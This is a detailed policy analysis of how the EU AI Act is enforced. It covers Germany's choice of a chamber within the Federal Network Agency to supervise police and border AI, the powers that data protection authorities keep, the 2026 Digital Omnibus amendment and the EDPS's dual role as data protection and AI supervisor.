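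Business groups welcomed the result. In *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt* (2026), Susanne Dehmel of Bitkom called the law good news for companies that develop or use AI because they now had more legal certainty. The TÜV-Verband, which represents Germany's technical inspection companies, also approved of concentrating market surveillance at the agency in *KI-MIG*, and called for the agency to build up capable structures quickly. This support mostly concerns the agency's general role, since few companies will ever sell a system to the police, and those that do would have had a clear contact under either arrangement.

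The argument against splitting powers loses much of its force because the KI-MIG already divides supervision among product authorities, BaFin, media regulators and the states. Most German police officers work for the states, so the chamber will not supervise most police use of AI. The government accepts up to sixteen state supervisors for police AI, so it can hardly object in principle to a seventeenth body at federal level. Its narrower argument about expertise is better, because coordination can only partly replace expertise.

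The law also leaves police AI systems with two supervisors. The Datenschutzkonferenz pointed out that data protection authorities stay responsible for these systems under the Law Enforcement Directive, so the draft created the duplicate structures it claimed to prevent. The government's own estimate supports this, since it included 4.6 extra posts for the federal commissioner, at about €1 million a year, to coordinate with the agency, write joint guidance and discuss difficult cases.

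The remark about fundamental rights caused the most anger. Meike Kamp, Berlin's data protection commissioner, objected that the ministry wanted to exclude these authorities from a very sensitive field precisely because they protect people's rights. The federal commissioner made the same point more drily at the Bundestag hearing, in the BfDI's *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). She called the passage a problematic generalisation and noted that the AI Act uses the independence of data protection authorities as its benchmark for the most sensitive systems. Neither reply fully answers the complaint about product regulation, which is new to most data protection authorities. However, the Federal Network Agency has no background in policing or asylum, and it isn't obvious which lack of experience would be easier to remedy.

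### Whether the Act had already decided the matter

Germany's state data protection authorities criticised the choice and also questioned its legality. Kamp argued that the AI Act had already assigned this supervision to data protection authorities and that German lawmakers could not decide otherwise.

That is hard to reconcile with the alternative in Article 74(8), and the EDPB would have had little reason to make its 2024 request if governments had no choice.

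The Datenschutzkonferenz made a more careful argument, accepting that the Article contains an alternative but reading it narrowly. It suggested that in some member states a separate independent body might already enforce the Law Enforcement Directive in place of the usual data protection authority. On this reading, the alternative is meant to let such a state name that body and use its experience, and a government could not use it to appoint a body new to this work.

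As evidence, the conference cited Recital 159 of the Act, which refers to the powers that the Directive has conferred on these market surveillance authorities. It took the wording to mean that they must already have held those powers. It also recalled that negotiators had accepted exceptions to the ban on police use of face recognition only on condition that suitable supervision was guaranteed.

This reading makes the second option in Article 74(8) redundant. A separate body that already enforces the Directive would count as a data protection authority under the first option, so lawmakers would have had no reason to add another. The recital suggests that they expected data protection authorities to be the supervisors in most countries, but a recital helps to interpret an article and cannot remove one of its options. The conference's own opinion opens by criticising the ministry for passing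 up the "possibility" of naming data protection authorities, which suggests that naming them was optional.

AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that studies automated decisions, took a more moderate position at the hearing. *Die nationale Durchführung der europäischen KI-Verordnung* (Sombetzki, 2026) treats the Article as evidence that independence and expertise in fundamental rights matter especially in these fields. That seems right, and the question is then whether the chamber has both.

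### Whether the chamber meets the conditions

The government considered several ways to make supervision independent, including making the whole agency independent or creating an independent department. After weighing "legal requirements" against "practical feasibility", it chose a chamber modelled on the agency's existing ruling chambers, which decide cases under other laws. The government argued that the word "authority" in the AI Act can cover a unit inside a larger body, as long as nobody outside the unit can instruct or supervise it.

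The KI-MIG's rule on instructions repeats the Directive's standard almost word for word. Sombetzki objects that the federal government has the last word on the agency's president and vice-president, and that the agency's advisory board only proposes candidates. The federal president then appoints them. This is also less of a problem than it may seem, because Article 43 of the Directive allows a government or a head of state to make the appointments if the procedure is transparent. The Bundestag elects the federal data protection commissioner, which gives that office a stronger mandate, but the Directive doesn't require an election.

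The Directive's demands for experience in data protection, staff of the authority's own choosing and a separate budget are harder to meet:

- **Experience.** The KI-MIG does not require the chamber's members to have any experience in data protection. Sombetzki notes that one vice-president is responsible only for energy, and that Germany's Digital Services Act legislation does prescribe relevant expertise for the head of its coordinating body. The government's explanation of how the chamber meets the Directive covers appointment, terms of office, staff selection and conflicting occupations, but not experience in data protection.
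- **Staff.** The chamber has an office of its own and may use the agency's employees, who answer only to the chamber while they work for it. Afterwards they may return to a part of the agency that the digital ministry supervises.
- **Budget.** The KI-MIG gives the chamber access to the agency's resources but no budget of its own, and the bill plans to cover the agency's extra costs from the digital ministry's budget. The federal commissioner has a separate chapter in the federal budget.

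The members' double role is a further difficulty. The president may take no instructions about a police system, but also runs an agency whose ordinary AI work is under ministerial supervision. A minister who cannot give an order about face recognition can still influence the agency's funding and its other tasks. The chamber's legality may depend on whether that counts as indirect influence.

The government can therefore defend its position by pointing to an explicit ban on instructions and a lawful method of appointment. The missing budget and the lack of any mention of data protection experience are harder to defend, because the Act refers to all of Articles 41 to 44, not just the rule on instructions. Parliament could have fixed both with a few more sentences. Without them, a company that contests one of the chamber's orders could argue in court that Germany never properly designated the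 authority that issued it.

### What the federal commissioner asked for

In October the joint conference to which the federal commissioner belongs demanded the supervisory role. In her paper for the March hearing, she criticised the government's reasons for withholding it, but her proposals concentrated instead on binding rules for cooperation. She may have concluded that the conference would not get the role, or simply that cooperation would matter whoever got it.

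Section 9(4) of the bill required market surveillance authorities to involve data protection authorities whenever a case fell within their remit. The BfDI found this too vague for cases where an authority must assess a risky system and decide what the provider has to do. In such cases, the two kinds of authority might reach different conclusions about the same data.

She proposed a two-level procedure. Data protection authorities would write and update guidelines, which market surveillance authorities would have to follow when a case raised a data protection question, so that simple cases could be handled quickly. In complex cases that the guidelines did not fit, the market surveillance authority would have to obtain the data protection authority's assessment and take it into account in the rest of the procedure. She based the proposal on the Court of Justice's ruling about Meta, which the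 EDPB had also relied on.

The commissioner also wanted the law to confirm that data protection authorities interpret Article 10(5) of the AI Act, which allowed providers to process sensitive personal data under certain conditions. She defended the authorities' right to run their own test environments for new products, such as the one her office already has.

Her two-level procedure would have helped with the government's worry about contradictory interpretations, with few drawbacks. The Bundestag did not adopt it. The published section 9(4) has the wording she had called insufficient, so each authority must work out for itself what involving the other means. Data protection authorities did get a firm role in the agency's test environment for AI, where they assess compliance with the Act's rules on reusing personal data. Parliament also added reviews of the new structure, in which the government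 must include these authorities. The first is due within 18 months, by late January 2028, and the second within three years.

### Posts and money

The German government estimated that the Federal Network Agency would need 43 posts for its work under the Act, about ten of them for support services such as personnel and IT. It put the agency's costs for this work at roughly €13.5 million in 2026, including €6.3 million for running expenses such as software and the test environment.

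The estimate gives a single figure of 28,480 working hours a year, or about 18 full-time staff, for the chamber and the agency's other market surveillance. These staff would have to cover recruitment software, school admissions and credit scoring outside BaFin's remit, as well as federal police and asylum systems. This is a small team even with help from the coordination centre, and the chamber will presumably get only part of it.

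Under the bill, the federal cybersecurity office would also need 13 posts, and a technical centre that advises security agencies on AI would need eight. The total cost to public administration is about €49 million a year. Of this, €33 million falls on the states and municipalities, which have yet to organise much of their supervision.

The staffing estimate does not guarantee that anyone will be hired, because the government left the details of posts and funding to the budget negotiations of the coming years. The Greens had asked for the agency's posts to be filled promptly once the law took effect, but on 10 June the committee recommended rejecting their motion, which no other group supported, according to the Bundestag (2026). This uncertainty directly affects the case for the agency, since the government had justified its choice largely by the need to bring scarce experts together in one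 place.

The chamber's workload may grow before its staff does. By 1 October 2026 the government had introduced a bill to use more AI in the migration administration, according to the Bundestag's *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Migrationsverwaltung* (2026). The chamber will supervise any high-risk system that a federal office uses for that purpose. Its first annual report to the Bundestag is due by 31 March 2027.

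## What the 2026 amendment changed and what powers data protection authorities keep

When a government gives AI supervision to another body, as Germany did for federal police and border systems, the country's data protection authority keeps considerable powers over AI. Most of them come from data protection law, which the AI Act leaves in place, and a few come from the Act itself. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the amendment in force since 27 July 2026, changed how these authorities obtain documents under the Act and transferred more supervision to the AI Office. It also postponed most of the duties that the new supervisors will enforce.

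### Powers that need no designation

Under the GDPR, a data protection authority can demand information, enter premises and order an organisation to change or stop its use of personal data. It can also impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. These powers apply regardless of how the AI Act classifies a system. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, who heads the EDPS, told members of the European Parliament in *Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act* (2026) that they extend to systems outside the high-risk category, where a market surveillance authority may have no competence. The Law Enforcement Directive requires states to give data protection authorities effective powers over police data, including the power to ban processing, but leaves fines to national law.

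Data protection authorities were using these powers on AI well before governments chose AI supervisors. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) covers such work from 2021 to 2025, including on children's data and automated decisions. Data protection law also applies to the training of general-purpose models, where national authorities have no enforcement role under the AI Act. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft published for consultation in July, suggest that companies collecting training data leave out websites whose operators clearly object to scraping.

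However, the GDPR only partly substitutes for the AI Act. It mainly binds whoever decides why and how to use personal data, which is often the organisation using a system rather than the company that sold it. A data protection authority can stop an employer from ranking job applicants with a faulty program, but it can't order the manufacturer to withdraw the program from the market, which a market surveillance authority can do.

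The GDPR may also become weaker. In October 2026 the campaign group noyb reported in *AI* (2026) that member states had backed a separate change to the GDPR, which it said would create "massive loopholes for AI".

The AI Act itself gives data protection authorities some further rights. Article 77 lets national bodies that protect fundamental rights obtain documentation kept under the Act if they need it for their own work. If the documents aren't enough to tell whether someone has broken fundamental rights law, they can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test of a high-risk system. Market surveillance authorities must also inform these bodies of serious incidents that involve a breach of fundamental rights law. Police must notify both the data protection authority and the market surveillance authority each time they use live face recognition in a public place.

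Data protection authorities also take part in regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised environments where companies can test new AI before selling it. Each member state must have one running by 2 August 2027. If a project uses personal data, Article 57 requires the organisers to involve the data protection authority in supervising how that data is used. Companies benefit from this because an authority that has taken an active part and given guidance cannot fine them under data protection law if they follow the sandbox plan and the guidance in good faith.

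### The ruling in Meta v Bundeskartellamt

Other regulators must also take account of how data protection authorities interpret the GDPR. The EU's Court of Justice explained this duty on 4 July 2023 in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (case C-252/21), which the EDPB and Germany's federal commissioner both relied on.

In 2019, the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, prohibited Facebook's owner from combining users' Facebook data, without their consent, with data from its other services and from outside websites. It considered this use of data incompatible with the GDPR and treated it as an abuse of a dominant position. The company challenged the decision, and a German court asked the Court of Justice whether a competition authority could judge compliance with the GDPR.

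The Court held that it could, if it needed such a finding to establish an abuse. But the treaties' duty of sincere cooperation requires the competition authority to check whether a data protection authority or the Court has already decided on the same or similar conduct. It may not depart from such a decision, though it remains free to draw its own conclusions under competition law.

If a competition authority is unsure about the scope of a data protection authority's earlier decision, or a data protection authority is already investigating, the competition authority must consult that authority and may have to wait for its decision. It must also consult if nobody is investigating but it suspects a breach of the GDPR. The data protection authority has to respond within a reasonable time. If it doesn't, or if it raises no objection, the competition authority may continue.

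The judgment concerned competition law, but the duty of sincere cooperation applies to every national authority, so the reasoning very probably covers AI supervisors too. The provider of a high-risk system that processes personal data must declare that the system complies with data protection law. If, for example, a telecoms regulator examining a recruitment system doubts that declaration, it should consult the data protection authority before deciding whether the system complies with the GDPR. It would not need to do so merely to check whether the system keeps proper logs.

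The ruling therefore protects a consistent reading of the GDPR but doesn't give data protection authorities a general veto over AI decisions. The EDPB has sought similar involvement for them in supervising online platforms. Its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) call for them to take part in drawing up codes of conduct under the Digital Services Act.

### More supervision by the AI Office

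The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, proposed on 19 November 2025, would have made the AI Office solely responsible for two large groups of AI systems. Marcelin describes these as systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider, and systems integrated into very large online platforms or search engines. The 2024 text already gave the AI Office powers over the first group, but the proposal would have excluded national supervisors. It made an exception for AI in regulated products.

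In their joint opinion of 20 January 2026, the EDPB and EDPS supported the proposal's general aim of making the Act easier to apply. They wanted a clear boundary between the AI Office and the EDPS, which supervises AI systems used by the EU's own institutions. The adopted text, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), confirms in its preamble that the AI Office has no competence over those systems. The list of exceptions in the new Article 75 doesn't mention them, but Article 74(9), which assigns their supervision to the EDPS, still applies.

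Parliament and the Council kept the central idea of the proposal but added exceptions for systems built on the provider's own model. Under these exceptions, national authorities still supervise systems in critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and certain systems that police forces, border authorities and financial institutions themselves provide. The exception for this last group is badly drafted because it applies "insofar as" the systems fall under Article 74(6), which deals with financial institutions. The rule on police and border systems is in Article 74(8), so the condition was probably meant only for financial institutions.

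The exception also does not cover private suppliers. If a company builds an asylum assessment tool on its own general-purpose model and sells it to a migration office, the AI Office supervises the company. The national Article 74(8) authority supervises the migration office, because the AI Office's sole competence covers users only if they are also the provider or belong to the same corporate group. The exception for point 8 of Annex III covers only justice, so none applies to AI meant to influence elections.

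For these suppliers, the amendment weakens the guarantee of independence that the EDPB had sought since 2021. The AI Office is part of the Commission, so it does not have to meet the Law Enforcement Directive's conditions. There is a practical case for the change because the AI Office already supervises the underlying models, and 27 authorities would otherwise examine the same company. Suppliers that build police tools on another company's model, or without an underlying model, stay under national supervision unless the tools form part of a very large platform.

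A national market surveillance authority that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office, through its state's single point of contact, to act. The AI Office must take "utmost account" of the request and reply within four months, but it may decline if it gives reasons. A data protection authority without a market surveillance role cannot use this procedure. It would have to either persuade the designated authority to make the request or submit a complaint itself, as any other organisation can.

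### A new route to documents

Under the 2024 version of Article 77, a data protection authority could request documentation directly and then had to inform the market surveillance authority. The Commission proposed sending such requests through the market surveillance authority, which would obtain the documents from the company if necessary. The EDPB and EDPS supported making cooperation simpler but wanted the market surveillance authority's role to be purely administrative, so that data protection authorities would keep their independence and existing powers.

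The final text adopts the new route and meets most of these concerns. The market surveillance authority must provide access "without undue delay", and both sides must help each other and exchange necessary information. The preamble confirms that fundamental rights bodies can still request information directly from companies where other laws allow it. The right of access is also wider. It used to cover documentation in relation to the high-risk systems in Annex III, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows, and now covers any information or documentation created or maintained under the Act that the authority needs for its mandate.

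Data protection authorities probably lose little from the change, because they can use their GDPR powers if an intermediary is slow. Equality bodies often have weaker investigative powers, so they will depend more on the market surveillance authority. Systems under the AI Office may also pose a difficulty, because Article 75a allows the Office to use the information it collects with its new powers "only for the purpose of this Regulation". Sharing documents under Article 77 arguably serves that purpose, but a company could dispute whether a data protection authority may then use them in a GDPR case.

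The joint opinion also dealt with several changes that affect data protection authorities less directly.

| Issue | Commission's proposal | EDPB and EDPS | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration of Annex III systems that providers consider not to be high-risk | End the duty | Keep it | Keeps it, but providers submit less information |
| Use of sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias | Extend it to other AI systems and models, with a looser test of necessity | Limit it to serious risks and keep the strict test | Extends it, but only where "strictly necessary" |
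| AI literacy of staff | Replace companies' duty with encouragement by states and the Commission | Keep companies' duty | Keeps a weaker duty to support literacy |
| EU-level sandbox run by the AI Office | Create it | Support it, with data protection authorities involved and an advisory role for the EDPB | Creates it, in "close cooperation" with relevant authorities, but gives the EDPB no role |

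The registration duty is probably the most useful of these to a data protection authority. Without it, a provider could decide its recruitment software was not high-risk, and no supervisor would know the software existed until someone complained.

### Supervisors without much to enforce

The Commission had proposed linking the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of technical standards, with 2 December 2027 as the latest date for Annex III systems. The EDPB and EDPS were concerned about the delay and asked lawmakers to consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as those on transparency. Parliament and the Council instead postponed all the high-risk duties to fixed dates, 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Parliament approved the amendment on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the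 European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

According to the amendment's preamble, the rules were delayed partly because governments were late to appoint the national authorities that were supposed to enforce them.

The amendment did not postpone Article 74(8), so on Zenner's reading the deadline for designating these supervisors fell sixteen months before the main duties for the systems they supervise begin. The amendment also postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so the provisions on incident reports and testing have little practical use until then.

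The supervisors can enforce the Act's bans, eight of which have applied since February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. These bans, for example, prohibit building face recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet, and restrict live face recognition by police. But a supervisor cannot yet require a police force's ordinary risk assessment software to meet the Act's standards on data quality, accuracy or human oversight.

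The new duties generally do not apply to high-risk systems already in use before December 2027 unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. AI in the EU's large migration and security databases has until 31 December 2030 to comply if it was in use before 2 August 2027.

For now, data protection authorities therefore have more law to apply to police AI than the new supervisors do. The Law Enforcement Directive already requires police to assess the risks of intrusive data processing and, in some cases, to consult the data protection authority before starting. But the delay gives new supervisors time to recruit, which a small body like Germany's chamber will need.

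### The EDPS as both data protection and AI supervisor

The AI Act itself makes the EDPS the market surveillance authority for the EU's institutions, bodies and agencies. The EDPS is also the notified body for certain biometric systems and still supervises these institutions' use of personal data. It can fine them under the AI Act, up to €1.5 million for a prohibited practice, whereas Germany's chamber cannot fine public authorities.

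Wiewiórowski told MEPs in March 2026 that the EDPS had set up a separate unit to keep its AI Act work organisationally independent of its data protection work. The EDPS moved staff from other units and recruited more staff with budgetary help from Parliament. The unit works with a network of AI contacts in the institutions and has started a pilot sandbox, partly to find out whether the EDPS has the skills and staff to run a full one.

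Through that network, the EDPS ran a voluntary survey of potentially high-risk AI across the EU administration. It found the highest concentration in employment and in the policy area of freedom, security and justice, which includes policing and borders. EDPS staff have since made study visits to Europol, the EU's police agency, and Frontex, its border agency. The survey may have missed systems because it was voluntary, but it gave the EDPS an early idea of where to direct its resources. National supervisors could run similar surveys before December 2027.

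Before the first bans took effect in February 2025, the EDPS also asked the institutions in writing to look for prohibited practices, stop any they found and report back. They reported none. This is mildly reassuring, but the institutions were assessing themselves, and some may have misjudged a borderline system.

The two roles also create a problem inside the EDPS. As a data protection authority, it is listed as a body entitled to information under Article 77, so one part of the EDPS can request documents from another. Wiewiórowski said the EDPS was considering new rules of procedure to govern this "dual mandate". The rules would have to protect confidentiality and limit sharing to what was strictly necessary, without weakening the powers or independence of either role.

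This experience somewhat weakens the argument that a single authority avoids duplication. If the two roles need separate units and formal rules for sharing documents, combining them saves less work. A single authority still has one head who can settle disagreements, which Germany's arrangement lacks. The EDPS is also an easier case than most national authorities would be, because it supervises a limited group of public bodies rather than a market of companies. Wiewiórowski named the scope of "the market" as the most important reason member states had chosen differently.

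### The joint guidelines on the AI Act and the GDPR

The Commission and the EDPB are preparing joint guidelines on how the AI Act and the GDPR fit together, but these are running late. In November 2025, Wiewiórowski expected them early the next year (Bertuzzi and Brandstätter, 2025, *Guidelines on EU AI Act and GDPR interplay ready early next year*). The date given in the joint opinion in January was "later this year". By March, a draft was due in the coming months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won’t wait for amendments*). In June, Roccia still expected a draft soon and thought a final version could follow by the end of 2026 (*A view from Brussels*). No draft seems to have appeared by early December, so final guidelines are very unlikely this year.

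Gintarė Pažereckaitė, an EDPB legal officer, described the plans at a conference in Dublin. The guidelines will cover transparency, risk assessments, bias detection and accountability, with concrete examples. They may let an organisation combine the AI Act's fundamental rights assessment and the GDPR's data protection assessment in one document. The amended Act already allows the fundamental rights assessment to include parts of the data protection assessment.

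A combined document would save work for a hospital or a benefits office, but two authorities might still interpret it differently. The guidelines could reduce such disagreements by explaining what each law requires. They cannot give the EDPB the power to settle those that remain, because its task is to ensure consistent application of the GDPR and it has no role in enforcing the AI Act.
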